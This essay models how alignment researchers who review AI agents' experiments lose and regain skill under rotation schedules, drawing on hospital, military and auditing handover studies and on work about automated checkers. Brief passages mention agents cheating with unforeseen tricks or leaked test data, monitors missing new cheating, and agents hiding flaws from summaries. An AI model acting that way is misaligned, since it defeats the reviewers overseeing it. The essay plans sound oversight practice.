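An experienced researcher needs at least enough time to get started again and complete one small experiment. If start-up takes a week and the experiment takes two or three, the minimum is three or four weeks. This estimate is based more on the structure of an experiment than on measurements. A team could improve it by recording the day each returning researcher first finds and explains a fault without help. If that usually happens in the third week, a two-week period is too short, even if the researchers say it is long enough.

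The maximum length depends mainly on the review work the researcher leaves behind. Colleagues have to cover those reviews, and the researcher's knowledge of what agents can do goes out of date. At the pace METR measured, agents' time horizon grows by about 40% in eight weeks and 70% in twelve. The researcher also probably learns less from each additional week of experiments, because a second experiment repeats many of the first one's lessons. Frequent short periods have a drawback too, because the team must hand over unfinished reviews each time the researcher leaves.

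Four weeks is therefore a sensible default, with a limit of eight for people who are expected to return to reviewing. Within that range, the end date should depend on the experiment. A researcher who finds a serious fault just before the period ends should stay another week to fix it and see whether the result changes, because that week may be more useful than the previous three.

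## Choosing a schedule: a worked model

A researcher who spends a quarter of the time on experiments could work on them for one month in every four or six months in every 24. The shorter cycle leaves less time to forget between hands-on periods, but start-up takes up a larger share of each one. A small model can show how these effects balance. Nobody has measured the rates it requires for research judgement, so the values below are illustrative.

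### Skill over a repeating cycle

Let skill run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of someone who runs experiments all the time. Skill here covers only the part of reviewing ability that depends on hands-on work, so a skill of 0.6 doesn't mean a reviewer finds 60% of errors.

Over a gap of *G* months, skill fades in proportion to what is left. The gap multiplies it by

*d* = exp(−δ*G*)

where δ is the monthly rate of forgetting. A hands-on period lasts *B* months. The first *s* months are start-up time and leave skill unchanged, and the remaining months multiply the shortfall from 1 by

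*a* = exp(−λ(*B* − *s*))

where λ is the monthly rate of relearning.

Suppose a researcher's skill is *x* at the end of a gap. The hands-on period shrinks the shortfall from 1 − *x* to *a*(1 − *x*), so skill rises to 1 − *a*(1 − *x*). The next gap multiplies this by *d*. After several cycles every gap ends at the same low point, which means that

*x* = *d*[1 − *a*(1 − *x*)]

and therefore

*x* = *d*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ad*)

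This example uses δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 a month, with a start-up time of half a month. At these rates, skill halves after about 14 months of reviewing, and each useful month of experiments removes 39% of the shortfall. With two months of experiments in every eight, *d* is 0.74 and *a* is 0.47, so skill is at its low point of 0.60 when experiments begin. It rises to 0.81 by the time they end, then falls back to 0.60 over six months of reviewing.

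| Schedule | Skill on return to review | Low point | Average while reviewing | Low point with no start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month in 4 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 2 months in 8 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 months in 12 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 6 months in 24 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

These are long-run figures, and early results will look better. On two months in eight, a researcher who starts reviewing with a skill of 1 has a skill of 0.74 at the end of the first gap, 0.65 at the end of the second and 0.62 at the end of the third, almost two years after the start. A team that judged the schedule after six months would greatly overestimate how well it works.

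### Why start-up time favours a medium cycle

Without start-up time, shorter cycles always give a higher low point. Long hands-on periods bring diminishing returns, because little shortfall remains by the end, and they come with long gaps between them. As cycles get shorter, the low point approaches 0.77, the highest level that can be maintained at these rates by spending a quarter of the time on hands-on work.

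Shorter cycles lose a larger share of hands-on time to start-up. If the researcher ran experiments for half a month in every two, start-up would fill every hands-on period and skill would eventually fall to zero. Moving from one month of experiments in every four to two in every eight raises the useful share of hands-on time from 50% to 75%, which slightly more than makes up for the longer gap between hands-on periods. Moving from three in 12 to six in 24 raises that share only from 83% to 92%, while the gap doubles to 18 months.

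The best cycle lies in between, at about six weeks of experiments every six months, with a low point of 0.61. Cycles ranging from one month in four to three months in 12 have low points within about 0.05 of that, so a team can choose among them for other reasons, such as how long its experiments take or how many handovers it can manage (one month in four requires twice as many as two in eight).

The ranking of the top schedules also depends on start-up time. If researchers halved it to a quarter of a month, the one-month-in-four schedule would have a low point of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for two months in eight. Doing some of the start-up work in advance could make more frequent rotation worthwhile.

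The low point matters most if something goes wrong at the end of a gap. Average skill is a better guide to how many errors reviewers miss over a year, and by that measure two months in eight and three in 12 are equally good. One month in four does worse because the researcher never gets above 0.67. In UW–Madison's *Employee 'work memory' affects rotation scheduling*, the industrial engineer David Nembhard described a similar problem among factory staff who rotate through half a dozen jobs, saying they "never really reached their highest sustainable level."

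The hands-on share can matter more than the length of the cycle. The low point is only 0.42 with four hands-on weeks in every 24, the example used earlier to define the terms, but 0.70 with two hands-on months in every six, a third of the time.

### Faster forgetting

The assumed rate of forgetting may be far too low. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to a meta-analysis of skill loss that pooled 189 data points from 53 studies. Cognitive skills had a half-life of about 48 days, and physical skills about 106 days. A half-life of 48 days corresponds to a δ of about 0.44 a month, nearly nine times the value above.

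With δ at 0.44 and everything else unchanged, the low points for the four schedules are 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and practically zero. One month in four is now close to the best possible cycle for a quarter share, but it saves almost nothing.

That result is too pessimistic, because Krakauer's curve levels off. The 48 days are the time people take to lose half of what they will eventually lose, which is less than half of their skill. If skill fades towards a floor *f* instead of zero, the same reasoning applies to the part above the floor:

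low point = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ad*)

With a floor of 0.5, fast forgetting gives low points between 0.50 and 0.54. Reviewers still lose nearly everything they would have lost without a rotation, and changing the cycle hardly helps. Spending half the time on experiments, two months in every four, would raise the low point to 0.64. At the original, slower rate, a floor of 0.5 gives low points of 0.79, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. A floor never changes which schedule is best, but it makes the differences between schedules smaller.

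Other recent models also include a floor. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), unused skill drifts towards a default level. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that skill moves towards 1 when people work alone and towards a floor when they rely on AI, at the same rate. If relearning were no faster than forgetting, practising for a quarter of the time could never keep skill's low point more than a quarter of the way from the floor to 1. The better results in the table depend on setting the relearning rate, λ, ten times as high as the forgetting rate, δ.

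Published estimates don't settle the value of δ. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted rates of skill loss in four fields and found that they differed about 25-fold, with flying skills fading slowly and exam knowledge quickly. Each rate came from a single measurement, which almost any curve could fit. A team would have to estimate δ from its own reviewers' results on planted errors.

### What models of rotation assume

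Researchers in operations management have combined learning and forgetting in mathematical models since the 1960s. *Interference-adjusted power learning curve model with forgetting* (Peltokorpi and Jaber, 2022) reviews models in which the time a task takes falls by a constant percentage each time a worker's total output doubles. One use it lists is deciding whether to spend a fixed training budget on four shorter sessions a year or two longer ones, which is similar to choosing between rotation schedules.

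These models differ on whether experience slows forgetting. Like the model above, a 1976 model by Carlson and Rowe has a fixed forgetting rate. In a 1996 model by Jaber and Bonney, the rate depends on how much the worker remembers at the start of a session and how long the break lasts. If experience does slow forgetting, senior researchers could take longer gaps than junior ones. The study of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania offers little support for this, since Hockenberry and Helmchen found no significant sign that time away harmed results less for surgeons who operated more.

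The shape of the decline is also uncertain. Hockenberry and Helmchen assumed that surgeons' skill decays exponentially, which makes the first days away the most harmful. But they also cite factory research in which each additional day of interruption did more damage than the last. If research skill declined that way, the model would underestimate the harm of long gaps.

Researchers will also differ in how fast they learn and forget. Nembhard and Uzumeri's *Experiential learning and forgetting for manual and cognitive tasks* found that workers who learned faster also tended to forget faster. For a researcher with twice the original λ and δ, the low point is 0.53 with one month in four and 0.49 with two in eight, so the shorter cycle is now better. A schedule chosen for the team's average rates may therefore suit few of its members.

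In many factory simulations, rotation reduces output. Allwood and Lee (2004), in *The Impact of Job Rotation on Problem Solving Skills*, simulated a production line that stopped whenever a problem occurred. Every form of rotation they tried lengthened the stoppages, because operators could no longer specialise in their own station's problems. *Modeling simultaneous worker learning and forgetting in dual resource constrained systems* (1999) found that with high staff turnover and fast forgetting, a worker might not reach full efficiency in even two departments. But Nembhard (2014), in *Cross training efficiency and flexibility with process change*, used data from a working factory and found that training people in about two tasks could be worth the lost production, though training them in more could do harm.

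An alignment reviewer has only two tasks, so Nembhard's result is mildly encouraging. But all three simulations measured production, and a rotation that slows experiments could still be worthwhile if it improves reviews.

People may also avoid work they have become bad at. *Simulating the Emergence of Task Rotation* (Zoethout, Jager and Molleman, 2006) modelled five workers who learned, forgot and got bored, and who refused any task for which their expertise had fallen below a threshold. When chances to rotate came less often than about once in 77 work cycles, the workers' second skill fell below the threshold before they could use it, and they specialised in one task permanently. The workers learned ten times as fast as they forgot, as in the worked example, but Zoethout and colleagues chose that ratio because it produced interesting behaviour.

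Krakauer's model has a similar trap, in which people whose competence drops below a threshold hand more work to a tool and so get even less practice. In one example, competence collapses when the tool is available 87% of the time and recovers only once availability falls below 38%. A rotation schedule can make researchers run experiments, but it can't stop a rusty researcher from asking an AI to debug them. Relying on the AI would lower λ just when the researcher most needs to relearn, so the low point after a long gap may be worse than the formula predicts.

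*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) makes a more optimistic assumption about experts. In its model, workers gain and lose skill in proportion to the gap between them and the AI, and a worker who is at least as good as the AI loses nothing. Senior researchers would then need no rotation until AI overtook them. This seems doubtful, given that experienced surgeons had worse results after only days away from operating. It is easier to accept the paper's finding that workers need more deliberate practice as AI becomes more reliable, because rarer failures give them fewer occasions to use their skill.

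The timing of a hands-on period can matter as well as its length. *Skill-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Resilient Manufacturing Supply Chains* (Sanoja, 2026) simulates a factory whose workers may do a job only while their skill stays above a certification threshold. Because training takes hours away from production and skills fade over time, the planning program tends to schedule training shortly before the factory needs the skills. A team that expects an important batch of results in June could likewise have its reviewers run experiments in April and May.

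### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

A laboratory must also decide how much human skill it wants, and good automated checks can make that skill seem less valuable. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and the AI safety researcher Eric Gan model an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated checker that sometimes fails. The organisation knows that skill fades, pays for practice and training, and bears the full cost of every error it misses.

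People and the checker each contribute evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error. If *E* is the total evidence and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. People without special training contribute 0.25 to *E*. The strongest checker contributes 16 and the weakest 2.25. Skilled reviewers add an amount that depends on how much practice and training the organisation has chosen to maintain.

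| Checker | Evidence from human skill | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker keeps no routine practice and only a little training. When human skill is 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise detection by about 10 percentage points with the weak checker, but by only 0.2 points with the strong one. While the strong checker works, that gain isn't worth the practice.

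When the checker fails, the evidence falls to 0.73, and reviewers miss almost four errors in five. They start retraining at once and have nearly caught up ten periods later, but by then they have let many errors through.

The strong checker is better on average, and Gan and Gan don't conclude that it is a mistake. Over a long run in which checkers are out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. These figures come from assumed parameters, including a 15% loss of skill per period, so only the direction of the effect could carry over to a real laboratory.

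Even the direction of this effect depends on the AI monitor being a substitute for human reviewers. A better monitor could make reviewers' skill more valuable if it caught the routine faults and left them the strange ones. Agents in the April 2026 project used tricks that no one had foreseen, which suggests that some review work is like this. But where the monitor and reviewers look for the same faults, such as leaked test data, the laboratory will be tempted to lengthen gaps as the monitor improves. Its detection figures won't show any loss of reviewers' skill, because they stay high as long as the monitor works.

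One safeguard is to set a minimum for unaided detection. In Gan and Gan's example, requiring reviewers to be able to find at least half of all errors without the checker does not raise costs with the weak or medium checker, but raises them by about 15% with the strong one. For a rotation, this means testing reviewers without the monitor and using the results to choose the hands-on share.

### How high the low point must be

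A reviewer could fail on the last day of a gap, so the minimum skill level has to be met even when skill is at its lowest. The minimum also needs a margin, because reviewers keep forgetting until new training takes effect.

Gan and Gan illustrate the margin with training that begins when the checker fails and first helps four periods later. Reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period. If they start exactly at the required level of 1, they have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 at the next three decisions. To have 1 left at the last of these, they must start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372 times the requirement. In general,

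starting skill = requirement / *q*^(*n* − 1)

where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *n* is the number of periods before new training counts.

At the worked example's original rate, with no floor, skill takes about two months to fall by 10%, so skill that starts at 1.372 times the required level stays above it for just over six months. If reviewers need a skill of at least 0.5 throughout, the schedule's low point must be at least 0.69. None of the four schedules with a quarter share meets that requirement, but two months in every six does. Six months is a long wait for researchers who can start an experiment within weeks, but a team that has just lost its monitor may cancel hands-on periods to keep up with reviews. If practice resumes early enough to help after three months, a low point of about 0.58 is enough, and the schedules of one month in four and two in eight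 roughly meet it.

Staggered schedules reduce the margin. Gan and Gan subtract training that is already under way, and when hands-on periods are staggered, someone is always about to return with fresh skills. This helps if the team can send that person the hardest reports. Checking work without the monitor may also be useful practice.

Reviewers can also become stricter during a failure. In Gan and Gan's example, rejecting 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the strong-checker organisation's detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, even though its reviewers are no more skilled. For an alignment team, this would mean asking agents to repeat many sound experiments.

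Sanoja's simulations suggest that it is worth training a reserve in advance when failures come without warning. Planning training around forecasts worked well when the factory's shortages were predictable, but under surprise shocks it had difficulty outperforming a simple policy of keeping a few extra people trained. The scenarios were invented, but an AI monitor suddenly failing to catch a new kind of cheating would be a similar surprise.

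Some requirements are too high for any rotation to meet. Gan and Gan's measure of skill has no upper limit, but on a scale that ends at 1, a requirement of 0.8 with a margin of 1.372 would mean a starting skill of 1.10, which even researchers who ran experiments all the time could not reach. The team would then need a second, independent checker, or would have to stop approving results until the first checker worked again.

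## What is lost when reviewers change places

The worked model includes only start-up time as a loss when a researcher moves between reviewing and experiments, but someone else also has to take over the reviewer's projects. Suppose a reviewer notices in March that an agent's baseline score is oddly low, asks for a repeat run, and then leaves to run experiments. The repeat arrives in April with a normal-looking baseline. The colleague who now reviews the project approves the result, because the notes record the request but not the suspicion behind it.

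*Continuity cost* is the knowledge and work that a team loses when people change places. When a reviewer moves, the team can lose knowledge of the project's history, earlier anomalies and unresolved doubts. A *handover*, the transfer of a review task from one person to another, is an attempt to pass this knowledge on. When a researcher leaves an experiment, the loss is mostly unfinished work, such as a fault traced to one of two files, or code that only its author understands.

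Losing a reviewer's doubt in a rotation is more dangerous than leaving an experiment unfinished, because nobody knows to look for the doubt. A team can see an unfinished experiment and decide whether it is worth a colleague's time.

### How many handovers a schedule creates

In a team of 12 whose members each spend a quarter of their time on experiments, nine people are reviewing and three are experimenting at any time. If a full cycle takes *C* months, each person leaves review 12/*C* times a year, so the team has 144/*C* departures a year.

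A project that takes *p* months to review may still be open when its reviewer leaves. If projects start at random times during a gap of *G* months, the chance of this is *p*/*G*, as long as *p* is no greater than *G*.

| Cycle | Gap | Departures from review per year | Average time between departures | Six-week projects that change reviewer | Three-month projects that change reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
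| 4 months | 3 months | 36 | 10 days | 50% | 100% |
| 8 months | 6 months | 18 | 20 days | 25% | 50% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 12 | 30 days | 17% | 33% |

There are more handovers than departures if reviewers have several projects open. If each has four, the team has 144 project handovers a year on the shortest cycle and 48 on the longest. These figures double if reviewers take their old projects back when they return.

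As a rough estimate, suppose a successor needs five hours to get to know each of four projects, and a researcher who returns to review abandons 40 hours of experimental work. The team then loses 60 hours per person each cycle. Over a year, the 12-person team loses 2,160 hours on a four-month cycle, 1,080 on an eight-month cycle and 720 on a 12-month cycle. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, the loss on the four-month cycle is more than one person's working year.

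These figures leave out the errors that successors miss, which could matter more than the hours. The best attempts to measure such errors come from hospitals.

### Why long stays make handovers look dangerous

Trainee doctors in teaching hospitals move to a new ward every few weeks, leaving their patients with a doctor who has never met them. Researchers can't simply compare patients who changed doctors with those who didn't, because longer stays are more likely to include a change, and the sickest patients tend to stay longest.

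For example, suppose that the doctors change every 28 days and that this does no harm. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are mildly ill, stay two days and have a 1% risk of dying. The other 100 are severely ill, stay 14 days and have a 10% risk. About 64 of the mildly ill patients and 50 of the severely ill will be in hospital on a change date. Among patients who change doctors, 4.9% will die, compared with 1.5% of the rest, so harmless handovers will appear to triple the death rate.

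The same problem would affect an alignment team that compared projects with one reviewer to projects with several. Difficult projects take longer, so they change reviewers more often, and they probably contain more errors anyway.

In *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality* (2016), Denson, Jensen and colleagues studied 230,701 patients at ten US veterans' hospitals. Their main analysis compared patients who arrived before a change of trainees (interns are in their first year, and residents are more senior), and died or went home within seven days after it, with all other patients. They adjusted for length of stay, age, illnesses and other characteristics. I.M. Matters' *End-of-rotation handoffs associated with in-hospital mortality, study finds* (2016) gives the results.

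| Who changed | Deaths in hospital, patients with a change | Deaths in hospital, other patients | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern only | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Resident only | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.16) |
| Both | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.18 (1.06 to 1.33) |

The unadjusted death rates in the first row give an odds ratio of almost 1.8. The adjustments reduced it to 1.12, so most of the apparent harm came from differences between the patients. Some of what remains may have the same cause, because hospital records don't capture everything about how ill a patient is.

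In a second analysis, Denson and colleagues compared patients admitted in the last two days before a change with patients admitted on the same two days a fortnight later. Grouping patients by when they arrived avoids selecting them for long stays. The death rates did not differ significantly. But this analysis left out most patients, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### Doctors at the end of a block of shifts

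*Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) used a similar idea on a larger scale. Hospitalists typically work for several days in a row and then hand their patients to a colleague. A patient who arrives near the end of a block will probably change doctors, while one who arrives early may go home before the handoff. The study compared patients admitted one or two days before a hospitalist's last working day with those admitted six or seven days before it. It covered 597,288 hospital stays of Medicare patients between 2011 and 2016.

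The date of admission relative to the doctor's schedule should have little to do with how ill the patient is, and the two groups were similar, with the late arrivals slightly healthier, if anything. By contrast, patients who saw two hospitalists during their stay were older and sicker than those who saw one. Their characteristics alone predicted a death rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.9% for patients who saw one.

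| Patients | Deaths within 30 days, handover likely | Deaths within 30 days, handover unlikely | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6% | 10.6% | −0.03 (−0.18 to 0.12) |
| Least ill quarter | 1.4% | 1.5% | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |
| Most ill quarter | 27.8% | 26.8% | 0.95 (0.51 to 1.40) |

Handovers therefore seem safe for most patients and may cause about one extra death per 100 among the sickest. The true harm could be greater, because Farid and colleagues could only estimate who was likely to have a handover. Some patients in the first group kept their doctor, and some in the second group did not.

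Among the sickest patients, nearly all the increase was in those admitted the day before the doctor's last working day, of whom 28.5% died. Of those admitted one day earlier, 27.2% died, close to the 26.8% and 27.1% for early arrivals. One possible reason is that a doctor who has known a very sick patient for only a day has little to pass on. If that is right, a reviewer should avoid taking on a difficult project shortly before leaving.

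Farid and colleagues stress that the result for the sickest patients is exploratory, and they call for other researchers to confirm it. Tiredness at the end of a block could also harm patients, although adjusting for the number of days the doctor had worked made little difference. A handover also brings in a second doctor who may notice something the first one missed, so the figures combine what patients lose and gain.

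Inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the increase was about the same in hospitals with and without trainees. This suggests that senior reviewers on alignment teams may also lose information at handovers, though they might assume that only beginners do.

### Changeover Mondays in Toronto

Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, studied 95,282 patients at four teaching hospitals in Toronto, where trainees usually changed wards on the first Monday of the month. A patient counted as exposed if the trainees changed on the first Monday after the patient's admission, and as a control if they didn't. All the patients were still in hospital that Monday, and the researchers measured length of stay from that day. A long stay therefore could not make a patient more likely to count as exposed.

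Exposed patients stayed 0.20 days longer, on top of an average stay of about six and a half days. They were no more likely to die or to need intensive care in the following week. On the day of the change, doctors discharged about 8% fewer patients, perhaps because they hesitated to send home someone they had just met. Earlier studies estimated delays of up to 1.6 days, but many of them gave patients with long stays more chances to count as exposed.

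A fifth of a day adds up to about 500 extra bed days a year across the four hospitals. In alignment work, the equivalent would be a new reviewer asking for one more run before approving a result. That causes little delay when a run takes half an hour, and is much better than approving the result too easily.

In July 2013, the hospitals moved the senior doctors' changeover to a Wednesday or Thursday, so that the whole team would no longer change at once. Before this, a changeover lengthened stays by 5%, and afterwards by 2%. The difference between the two periods was not statistically significant, so staggering may have removed more than half of the increase or none of it. Other changes in the hospitals over those nine years could also have affected the comparison.

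The studies also differ on which patients are harmed most. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* (Chousterman, Pirracchio and colleagues, 2016) compared the first month of trainees' six-month rotations with the fifth at 38 French intensive care units. Overall, the rotation had no effect on deaths. But among the least ill patients, the odds of dying were 1.65 times as high in the first month as in the fifth, the reverse of the pattern among Farid and colleagues' patients.

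Chousterman and colleagues suggest that senior doctors supervise the sickest patients closely and leave newcomers more freedom with the rest. This is plausible, though either study's result could also be due to chance in how patients were divided into groups. The French comparison also measures the combined effect of the trainees being new to the unit and information being lost at the handover.

### A trial that assigned handovers at random

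Anaesthetists sometimes hand over to a colleague in the middle of an operation. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies and found that patients had a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications when this happened. Thirteen of the studies relied on past records, and most of them adjusted for how long the operation lasted. Some bias may remain, because anaesthetists are most likely to need relief during long and complicated operations.

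The other study, *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022), was a randomized trial that assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres either to a complete handover during surgery or to no handover. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about two percentage points. A rise of 44% would have taken the rate from 33% to more than 47%.

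The trial is a strong reason to distrust the larger estimates from past records. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer can leave a project safely. The first handover typically came about two and a half hours into the operation, so the new anaesthetist had only a short history to learn, and monitors showed much of what mattered. A research project may have months of history, and no monitor shows which doubts are still unresolved. But a new reviewer can take a day to read the file, whereas an anaesthetist has to act at once.

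### Commanders and stable units

Armies have faced the trade-off between individual development and continuity on a larger scale. For most of the 20th century, the US Army moved people in and out of units one at a time, even during wars, to give them experience in a variety of posts. In *Forging the Sword*, Towell (2004) describes the alternative, *unit manning*, in which soldiers stay together for about three years. Its supporters argue that soldiers who know each other fight better, and that a stable unit can move on to harder exercises instead of repeating the basics for each newcomer.

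Towell found the link between stability and military effectiveness "less clear than often asserted." American units fought well despite constant turnover in the Second World War, and also in Korea and Vietnam until other problems damaged morale. Towell argues that the cohesion of German units, the usual example of the benefits of stability, had other causes as well.

In the 1980s, the Army tried unit manning in a programme called COHORT. Towell concludes from COHORT that stable units perform well only if they also have capable leaders and increasingly demanding training. A panel overseeing the programme advised the Army's behavioural scientists not to bother measuring whether more cohesive units were more resilient in battle. When the Army adopted a similar policy in 2004, it still had not tested whether stability improves combat performance.

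During the Vietnam War, officers often commanded a unit for only six months. Reviewers on an eight-month cycle would also spend six months at a time in their post. Corcoran (1989) noted in *Maneuver Company Commanders and Their Battalion Commanders in Vietnam* that criticism of short command tours was widespread. Pentagon analysts had addressed the issue in a January 1968 article, "Experience in Command vs. Battle Deaths". Two months later, their monthly report carried a rebuttal from the US command in Vietnam. Both appear in the twelve-volume collection *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975).

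A comparison of casualties under new and experienced commanders is open to dispute even if the records are perfect. Heavy fighting kills and wounds commanders as well as soldiers, so a battalion with many casualties is more likely to have a new commander, and new commanders would have worse records even if experience made no difference. A fairer test would compare the same battalion shortly before and after a planned change of command, since the fighting does not affect a date fixed months earlier. Manzoor and colleagues rely on the same principle when they use changeover Mondays.

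An alignment team can learn little from the military debate about how long a cycle should be. Combat units also depend on trust and practised teamwork, which matter less to someone who reviews reports alone. But Towell concludes that well-trained and well-led units may tolerate some turnover, which suggests that handovers alone don't rule out rotation.

### Auditors and the value of a fresh view

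In auditing, the purpose of rotation is to change the reviewer. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 limits the lead partner on a US public company's audit to five consecutive years. A new partner has no past judgements to defend and may question an accounting treatment that the previous one had stopped noticing. But the new partner doesn't know the client as well, and may miss a change that would have seemed strange to someone with five years' experience of the company.

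Alignment review could also benefit from a new reviewer. Someone who has approved three results based on the same benchmark will find it hard to conclude that the benchmark was flawed. A successor has less reason to defend the benchmark. This benefit partly offsets the loss of continuity, and is largest for long projects, where the first reviewer has made the most commitments.

Auditors change partners after years, however, while a reviewer on an eight-month cycle leaves after six months of reviewing. A team that wanted only a fresh view would need far fewer handovers. The skills people regain from running experiments have to justify the frequent changes.

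A careless handover can also take away the new reviewer's fresh view. In its summary of the study by Denson and colleagues, AHRQ PSNet (2017), a US government site on patient safety, mentions *anchoring* as a possible source of harm at the end of a rotation. A doctor who anchors sticks too closely to a first impression, such as the previous doctor's diagnosis. If a departing reviewer writes that a project is "basically sound", the next one may check it less carefully.

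To avoid this, the new reviewer could read the latest results before seeing any notes, write down what seems doubtful, and then compare this list with their predecessor's. The comparison would show which problems the new reviewer could not have known about and which ones the predecessor had stopped noticing. The exercise takes little effort, but the trials of structured handover described below did not test it.

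### Structured handovers

The best-known handover method in hospitals is I-PASS, which combines training and supervision with a fixed five-part list of what to pass on. Research reviewers can adapt all five parts.

| Part | In a hospital | For an alignment reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much harm a wrong approval could do |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far | What the agents have tried, including odd results |
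| Action list | What the next doctor must do | Runs and checks still to come, with the reason for each |
| Situational awareness and contingency plans | What may go wrong and how to respond | What result would confirm or remove each doubt |
| Synthesis by receiver | The new doctor repeats the main points | The new reviewer explains the doubts in their own words |

In the suspicious baseline example, the third and fourth parts would have helped most. The colleague would have known what to look for after reading a note like "repeat run requested because the baseline may have used the wrong data; check the data file even if the score looks normal."

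*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, a 2014 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that after nine children's hospital programmes introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the hospitals had not simply become safer overall. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, about as long as before.

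However, these hospitals had no control group, and at three of the nine, errors did not fall significantly even though handovers improved. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a later project at 32 hospitals, where doctors reported 47% fewer cases of major harm from handovers after their hospitals adopted I-PASS. The doctors knew about the change, so they may have judged the new handovers more favorably.

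A randomized trial was less encouraging. In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) assigned 18 ward teams in Vancouver either to a structured handover, with 45 minutes of training, or to their usual practice. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients to the night doctor. But reviewers of the medical records found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients the trained teams handed over and 4.1% of the other teams' patients, a difference that chance could easily explain. Death rates were also similar.

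Only 20 patients had errors, so the trial could not have detected even a halving of the error rate. The trained teams also didn't fully follow the method. They were supposed to meet the night doctor in person at a fixed time, but did so for only 49% of the patients they handed over. The control teams did so for 38.5% without any instructions. An alignment team that writes a good template may likewise find that people fill it in hastily on their last afternoon.

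Most of this research covers handovers at the end of a shift, when the first doctor will be back the next day. A reviewer who leaves for two months is more like a doctor finishing a rotation, and hospitals had no agreed standard for those handovers, according to AHRQ PSNet. I.M. Matters quotes an editorial pointing out that only three of the ten hospitals in Denson and colleagues' study reliably used spoken handovers at the end of a rotation. The others relied mainly on written notes, which a successor can't question.

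Some hospitals have introduced a "warm handoff", in which the two doctors talk directly. In the interview *End of Resident Rotation May Be Risky Time For Hospitalized Patients*, a researcher on the Denson study said that it was unlikely to do harm but that its effect on patients still needed study. Golob, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Panel Handoffs for New Interns in Internal Medicine Residency Continuity Clinics*, introduced such meetings at nine clinics, where departing doctors picked out their high-risk patients and discussed them with their successors. New doctors who had taken part were more likely to prefer warm handoffs, but this does not show that patients were safer.

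Agents could draft the project summary from their logs, which would save hours, but they should not write the list of doubts. The reviewer's task is to check the agents' work, and an agent that has hidden or missed a flaw will leave it out of the summary too.

### Overlap

A departing reviewer could spend a final week working alongside the successor. If each departure takes one extra person-week, a team of 12 on a four-month cycle would spend 36 person-weeks a year on overlap, about 6% of its total time. This falls to 3% on an eight-month cycle and 2% on a 12-month one. None of the trials above tested a full week of overlap, so it is hard to justify for every project.

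Alignment teams have an advantage over hospitals here because the former reviewer is probably still in the same building, so the successor can ask a question two weeks later, when they know enough to ask a good one. One scheduled half-hour conversation would be enough for most projects. Unlimited questions would interrupt the former reviewer's hands-on period and gradually turn it back into review.

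When a researcher leaves experimental work, finishing the current experiment is more useful than overlapping with a replacement. A researcher who starts nothing new in the last week before the move can complete the experiment and write down what failed. If a colleague must continue it, the researcher should pass on the suspected causes of each fault along with the code.

### Staggered departures

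Staggering departures spreads out the handover work and ensures the team always has someone who has followed recent projects. It does not reduce the number of handovers, and an individual project still loses its only reviewer.

Assigning reviewers in pairs solves that problem. Suppose two people on an eight-month cycle share a project. One runs experiments in months 1 and 2, and the other in months 5 and 6. They both review in months 3, 4, 7 and 8, so whoever leaves has just spent two months reviewing with the one who stays. But two people have to follow the project, which takes too much staff time for routine work.

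The hospital evidence for staggering is suggestive at best. In Denson and colleagues' main analysis, the odds of death were highest when the intern and the resident changed together, but the confidence intervals for the three groups overlap. In Toronto, the delay shrank after the hospitals separated the changeover days, but not by a statistically significant amount. Staggered dates take almost no effort to arrange, so a team can reasonably adopt them on this evidence. Pairing needs a better reason, such as a project whose approval would be hard to reverse.

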